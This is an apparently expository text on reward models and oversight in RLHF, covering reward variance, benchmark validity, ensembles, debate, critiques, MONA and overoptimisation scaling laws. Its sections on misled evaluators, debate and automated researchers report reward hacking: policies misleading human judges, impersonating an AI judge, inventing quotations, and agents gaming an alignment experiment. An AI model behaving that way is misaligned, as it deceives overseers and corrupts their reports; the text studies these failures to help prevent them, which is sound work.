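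Their experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and tracked a gold reward, which was a stronger reward model's score used in place of the true reward. The researchers built one perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. The policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an ordinary reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training this advantage disappeared, as the gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

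After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the artificial one, so they can't support a general claim that accuracy hurts.

The choice of test pairs also affected which reward model looked better. A reward model trained only on other models' responses judged 76% of pairs of such responses correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself. One trained only on the policy's responses got 63% of the other models' pairs right and 66% of the policy's. The first would score higher on a typical benchmark, but reward models of that kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

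Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another. This is a particular worry when the new policy is stronger, because a reward model that easily separated the old policy's good and bad answers may give nearly equal scores to the new policy's uniformly decent ones.

Wrong scores also vary in how much damage they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on training:

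- Harmful errors include a high score for a bad response, which invites reward hacking. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if the policy already writes it often, because training may stall there.
- Harmless errors include a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, since training will generally not make that response more likely. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect.
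- Beneficial errors give too low a score to a mediocre response that the policy writes often. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre response was much likelier at the start, training on the true reward got stuck on it. Scoring it at −1 sent the policy straight to the best response.

An error on a rare response may be harmless in a short training run but not in a long one, because the initial probability below which a response counts as rare enough in the proof shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

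Shang and colleagues used these categories to build an accuracy measure that does not penalise a ranking error if the wrongly favoured responses score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models on four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

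### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a public leaderboard. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark, tended to give worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them new and written by people. In five of its six areas, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The sixth tests whether it gives similar scores to equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" when a user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

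They then checked what the scores predict. For best-of-16 sampling, in which a fixed policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one, benchmark scores correlated with results at 0.87 across 113 reward models. The relationship was very different with PPO. The table shows five of the 17 reward models they used to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. That policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The two results columns average different sets of tasks, so results can be compared only within a column.

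| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting model as the policy, preference labels deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Same starting model, Tulu preference data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same starting model, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same starting model, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

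The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but scores above about 50 are a poor guide to PPO results. The reward model with the highest score barely changed the policy's performance. It was trained from a different post-trained model than the policy was, although both descend from the same Llama base model. PPO also did worse when its prompts differed from the reward model's training prompts, as in the row where the reward model was trained only on Skywork data and PPO used Tulu prompts. Best-of-16 sampling is less sensitive to these mismatches because it leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to rank the policy's responses.

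Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model. They also found that training for two passes over the comparisons sometimes works better than the usual single pass.

### Making the reward more cautious

If one reward model makes odd mistakes, comparing its scores with those of other reward models might reveal them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

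Suppose the five models give one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first response ahead, 3 to 2.5, because of a single suspicious score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 2.5 to 2, and ranking by the mean minus half the variance also puts it ahead, 2.5 to 1.

A 7-billion-parameter model supplied both the gold reward and the training labels in this study. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

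Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Comparisons determine only score differences, so one ensemble member might score every response 10 points higher than another does, which makes the lowest score in the ensemble meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

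They also pretrained five models from scratch so that ensemble members could differ in more than fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as measured by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members also differed in pretraining.

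But no ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. When the researchers trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. In a separate task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. The policy had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models made the same mistake, so their agreement wrongly suggested low uncertainty.

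A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile the two studies. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on their average approaches one trained on the gold reward as more models are added. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share. Randomly flipped labels, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, mostly create errors that averaging removes, while a labelling habit such as rewarding copied sentences creates shared errors.

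More varied ensembles should help, but they are hard to build. Pretraining several models is expensive, and using reward models from other model families risks the mismatch that made the top-scoring reward model unhelpful in the PPO experiments.

A newer approach keeps a single reward model and allows for its errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assumes that for each prompt, the true rewards may differ from the reward model's scores by a total of up to δ. Older robust methods maximise the reward when this error is distributed in the most damaging way. The new method minimises the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy's reward could fall short of that of the best policy for the same true rewards.

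If three possible responses have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1, a policy that trusts the scores always writes the first response. The older method splits its probability equally between the top two, because the worst case is always an error in the score of whichever response the policy writes most. Minimising regret gives 60% to the first and 40% to the second, which hedges but still uses the ranking. When δ is 0.2 or less, the regret-minimising policy writes only the first.

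During training, the method adds a bonus to the reward of sampled responses. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely writes. The budget δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. With a policy of half a billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 above its starting level, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO, 1.27 for GRPO (a variant that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt), and 0.79 for the older robust method.

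Two ensembles in the same comparison peaked at 0.94 and 1.00, below plain PPO, so ensembles don't always help. The results for the new method also need some caution because they compare each method at its peak, which a developer can't identify without a gold reward. Wang and colleagues also set the initial budget using a stronger reward model, which someone training a frontier model may not have.

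### Judges that reason before scoring

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis of a response before giving its verdict. In the analysis, it can redo a calculation or check whether the response followed each instruction. This should help most where quality is hard to see at a glance.

The results from RewardBench 2 fit that expectation, though they date from mid-2025 and there are now newer models of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model used as a judge, scored 89.8 on mathematics, compared with 77.6 for the best conventional reward model, which had 8 billion parameters. The conventional model scored higher on detecting off-topic answers, with 98.4 to Gemini's 80.5, and also scored higher overall. Gemini is a far more capable model, so the gap in mathematics can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The PPO experiments included no reasoning judges, so they don't show how well a policy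 learns from one.

Tied ratings are one likely obstacle. When Malik and colleagues asked AI judges to rate each of four answers from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several of them the same rating. If every response sampled for a prompt gets an 8, the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Averaging several independent ratings, or having the judge rank the responses together, would probably break some of the ties but require more computation. An AI judge that reasons may also still prefer its own answers or whichever answer comes first.

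### Checks to run before training a policy

Most of the useful checks need just one batch of data. The developer takes the prompts planned for training, samples perhaps 16 responses to each from the starting policy, and scores them all with the candidate reward model. Trusted evaluators then judge a subset.

1. Measure accuracy on pairs from this batch, and give it more weight than a leaderboard score.
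2. Look at the spread of scores within each prompt, after putting all candidate reward models on the same scale. Prompts on which every response scores about the same will teach the policy little.
3. Compare the top-scoring response to each prompt with a random one, counting length, lists, copied text and flattery. The preference data alone would not have revealed the taste for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.
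4. Reword some responses without changing their meaning and score them again. Pan and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift reward scores substantially.
5. Score the batch with a second reward model built on a different pretrained model, and read the responses on which the two disagree most. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may share an error.
6. Train a version that outputs distributions of scores, and read the responses with the widest ones. They may show that annotators were applying different standards.

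The same batch can also give a forecast of what training will do. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed how to estimate the effect of optimal training from the starting policy's samples alone. If response $i$ has reward model score $r_i$ and trusted score $g_i$, the expected gain in the trusted score for a prompt is about

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$$

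The first term reweights the samples as the optimal policy would. Suppose three responses have reward model scores of 0, 1 and 2 and trusted scores of 0, 2 and 1. At β = 1, the formula predicts that the reward model's score will rise by 0.58 and the trusted score by 0.15. At β = 0.1, it predicts that the reward model's score will rise by 1.00 and the trusted score won't rise. The developer can therefore predict overoptimisation before training the policy.

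The forecast describes the optimum, and PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of it in the paper's experiments. The forecast also covers only responses that appear in the batch. If a flaw in the reward model affects one response in 20,000, a batch of 16 responses per prompt will almost certainly include none of the affected ones, but a long training run may produce some and make them common.

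## Getting usable judgements when the model outperforms its evaluators

Every check on a reward model compares its scores with judgements that the developer trusts. If a policy writes a proof that no available evaluator can follow, the developer has no trusted judgement to check the scores against, and any comparisons involving that proof are also unreliable as training data.

### Why preference learning trains for approval

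A comparison records which answer an evaluator chose, but not whether that answer was right. Even a reward model that predicts these choices perfectly therefore predicts only what evaluators approve of. This is harmless if evaluators can recognise a correct answer, but otherwise the model rewards whatever else sways them, such as a confident tone or an impressive quotation.

Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one equally often, and evaluators choose the wrong one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer 0.2 higher, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes it 88% of the time. If the same evaluators compared this policy with the reference policy, they would prefer the new one about 52% of the time, which would look to the developer like a small improvement.

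### The study of misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens with real people, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the policy chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote Python programs, each of which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

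The policies had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the proxy reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

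The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how their judgements changed after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

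| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the policies were correct. On the reading task, which had two options, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than random guessing. They had done only slightly better than guessing when judging the model's answers from before training. Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

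After training, the reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the proxy reward was the cause. They also tested a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the RLHF-trained model. It did little better than chance, although a similar probe had detected flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

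### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the original study's code. It cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the text the policy received, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

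Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model and a newer policy (Llama 3.1), and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer policy but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely improved, though it did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two set-ups. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

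In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say truncation is common outside the richest labs. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people without time to check long sources.

The critique refutes the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect in the reading task. The human results still show that a policy trained on a reward that can't check correctness may fool people who have the source in front of them. Neither team tested the case most relevant to a developer training a stronger model, in which the policy has the full story and the reward model doesn't.

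### Results with stronger models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports results consistent with the original study. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

The clearest repeat with a stronger model is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdict was the reward. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

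In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge saw the whole problem, so missing text can't explain this result.

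Asking the judge to compare two solutions did not help. The policy hacked that reward faster than the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

Later work has found the same pattern, but with an AI judge. The best-known case with human judges is the GPT-4o update that flattered users, who liked it. No one seems to have repeated the human study with a strong policy and complete information yet.

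### Learning more than the labels contain

A strong model may already know the right answers, in which case flawed labels only have to show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

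$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, then PGR is 0.5.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered from about zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In reward modelling, which involved predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, they usually recovered about 10%.

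Burns and colleagues list the poor reward modelling result as an open question, but their experiments offer some clues. Training the student on the text of the conversations first, without preference labels, raised PGR by 10–20 percentage points. Perhaps base models represent human preferences less clearly than they represent, say, whether a review is positive. Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Combining the extra training on text with stopping at peak accuracy brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

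Other remedies worked only on some tasks. Adding a loss term that reinforced students' own confident predictions raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between supervisor and student was widest. Using a chain of intermediate-sized models, each trained on labels from the one before, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

The "correct" labels in reward modelling were human preferences, so even a model with a perfect score would only have learned to predict what people approve of, including when they are mistaken. The experiments also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy on its scores. Human errors may also be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students, because the future models' pretraining data is full of human writing.

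Much of the follow-up work is about which weak labels to trust. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the weak supervisor must be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset of forum answers, then labelled the rest to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. With labels weighted by confidence, the trained models beat their starting versions 56.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for training on human labels. Another preference model picked the winners, so these win rates also measure predicted approval.

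A supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of its labels if it is confident in wrong ones. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to learn when to trust a weak supervisor, cites evidence that training on such labels can make the student model fail completely when the data changes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a related problem, that the gains of reward models trained on weak labels may not carry over to a different kind of preference.

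The highest score came from Claude agents in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two people first spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, with small open-weight models as teacher and student. The agents then reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. But they reward-hacked the experiment in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could use PGR to improve their methods only because correct labels existed, and a developer lacks such labels when a model outperforms all its evaluators.

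### AI-written critiques

A developer can also try to improve the labels, an approach known as scalable oversight. The simplest aid is a critique, in which a second model looks for flaws in an answer and the evaluator checks the ones it reports. This helps because, for example, confirming that a program crashes on a particular input is much easier than finding that input.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critics help AI judges assess models stronger than themselves, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, the model that wrote the answer defended it unopposed. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved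 fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked much less themselves once they had a critique to read. So the method assumes that the critic knows something the judge doesn't, and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. A developer can test both assumptions on problems with known answers. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and none of these models had been trained against the judge.

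### Debate

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Ideally, each side challenges the weakest step in the other's argument until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. In theory, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a judge with limited computing power can certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that certifying answers does not ensure that a model in training learns the right function.

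Kenton and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence about training. They trained one model in two roles, as a solver and as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training on the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful than the two-point gain because developers can't tell when to stop training without known answers.

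The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every prompt because the judge mistook length for quality. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for part of the loss.

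Debate relies on the judge being easier to convince of the truth than of a falsehood. One experiment casts some doubt on this. A model learned to recognise wrong solutions well when trained to classify them, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI advocate left it at about 50%. In another experiment, weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

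These improvements are real, but judgements that are right only 57.6% of the time on two-option questions make poor training labels. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A correct verdict also doesn't rule out manipulation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater who states only truths can still choose a framing that influences the judge's later decisions.

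### Splitting a task into parts

An evaluator who can't judge a long analysis may still be able to judge each calculation in it. Recursive reward modelling trains helper models to evaluate the parts and uses their judgements to help people evaluate the whole. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where many steps have answers that can be checked, and it is too early to rank these methods for open-ended work by AI agents.

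The recent experiment closest to step-by-step judging is a side result from Kenton and colleagues. They had the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked below the baseline, then fell quickly. But the judge still gave one verdict on the final answer, so the experiment tested only the effect of the numbered format.

Decomposition assumes that good parts add up to a good whole and that small errors of judgement don't accumulate. An evaluator who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of judging all 20 steps of a task correctly, if the mistakes are independent. Each part can also look acceptable when the overall plan is bad.

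### Approving steps by foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. If an early action makes a later check easier to pass, training reinforces it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive, which they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action gets credit only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

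where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but training only encourages steps that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rated whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that bad code could pass. When trained using MONA with the same rewards for each step, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests.

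In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model didn't do this.

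The third test was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time. MONA reduced that to zero, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. The overseer in that comparison had perfect foresight. With a learned overseer, Heath's best run also showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, which may explain much of the failure.

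MONA requires an overseer who can recognise a useful step beforehand and whose approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model finished the loan task, the hidden signals returned. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as a flattering reply or code that stores the expected test outputs. And it loses good plans that the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top Go players, would probably have received little approval.

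### What survives

As models become more capable, RLHF's training method remains useful in more cases than unaided human judgement, its usual source of feedback. The Bradley-Terry loss works the same way whether an evaluator judged alone, read a critique or watched a debate, and a reward model can learn to predict an overseer's approval of single steps. Unaided human judgements of finished work become unreliable first, on tasks where a wrong answer can look right. They remain useful for tone and taste, because people's informed reactions to these are much closer to what the developer wants.

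Pairwise comparison may be a poor format for tasks with a right answer. Kenton and colleagues' policy hacked comparisons faster than it hacked verdicts on single answers, though this is one result with one AI judge. Until there is more evidence, it seems sensible to ask aided evaluators whether each answer is correct, and to use comparisons only to choose between answers judged correct.

People still have to decide what the aids should achieve and check that they work. Developers can do this check by mixing problems with known answers into the evaluators' normal work and tracking how often the evaluators approve wrong answers as training proceeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the 5% significance level, developers need roughly 360 wrong answers at each of two checkpoints. If false approvals rise along with overall approval, the policy is probably learning to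 persuade. However, developers can only include problems that someone has already solved, so a good result is weak evidence about much harder ones.

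## Deciding how hard to optimise the reward model

A developer with a decent reward model still has to decide when to stop training the policy on it. Stopping too early wastes improvement that the comparisons could have supported, but too much training can leave the policy worse than when it started. The developer can't use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because the score keeps rising whether the policy is getting better or worse.

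### How the gold reward rises and falls

Tracing this rise and fall with human labellers would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

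The gold reward first rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the constants α and β differ between the two methods. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α measures how much of the early optimisation turns into real improvement, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling it lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning it lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, best-of-n sampling peaks at $d$ = 2, or 4 nats.

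The formulas also give the cost of misjudging the stopping point, whatever the values of α and β:

| KL divergence when training stops | Share of peak gain kept, best-of-n | Share of peak gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal divergence costs less than overshooting to twice it, so a developer who is unsure should stop early.

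For best-of-n sampling, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so an upper limit can be calculated without any measurement. This limit is 1.84 nats at n = 16, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. The actual divergence can be much smaller. If a policy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, picking the best of 1,000 answers moves it by only 0.69 nats, because there are only two possible answers. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

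The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" According to a small reward model, the best of ten answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

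Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mostly because of responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, and the gold reward is also normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward keeps rising half as fast as the proxy. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution could also be responsible.

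### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across reward model sizes while β shrank, and the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats and raises the gain there by about a third.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a minimum of about 2,000. Reward models trained on fewer barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

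Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method doesn't carry over to another. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, a developer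 who measures quality during training can get the same protection from overoptimisation by stopping early.

Fresh labels should do more, because they correct the reward model where the policy now is. Suppose a developer splits a run into $k$ rounds of equal distance, and before each round collects comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model. If α and β don't change between rounds and the distances add up, the total gain is

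$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

At the distance where a single run would have peaked, two rounds would give 1.7 times the gain of one, and four rounds 2.4 times. Each extra round adds less than the one before, a pattern that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also stresses. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind these figures but didn't test it, and it is probably too optimistic. It implies that a developer who also trains for longer can reach $k$ times the original peak with $k$ rounds, however large $k$ is. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

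### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump-shaped curves. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset, and its verdicts served as the gold reward. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. IPO was less prone to the problem, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

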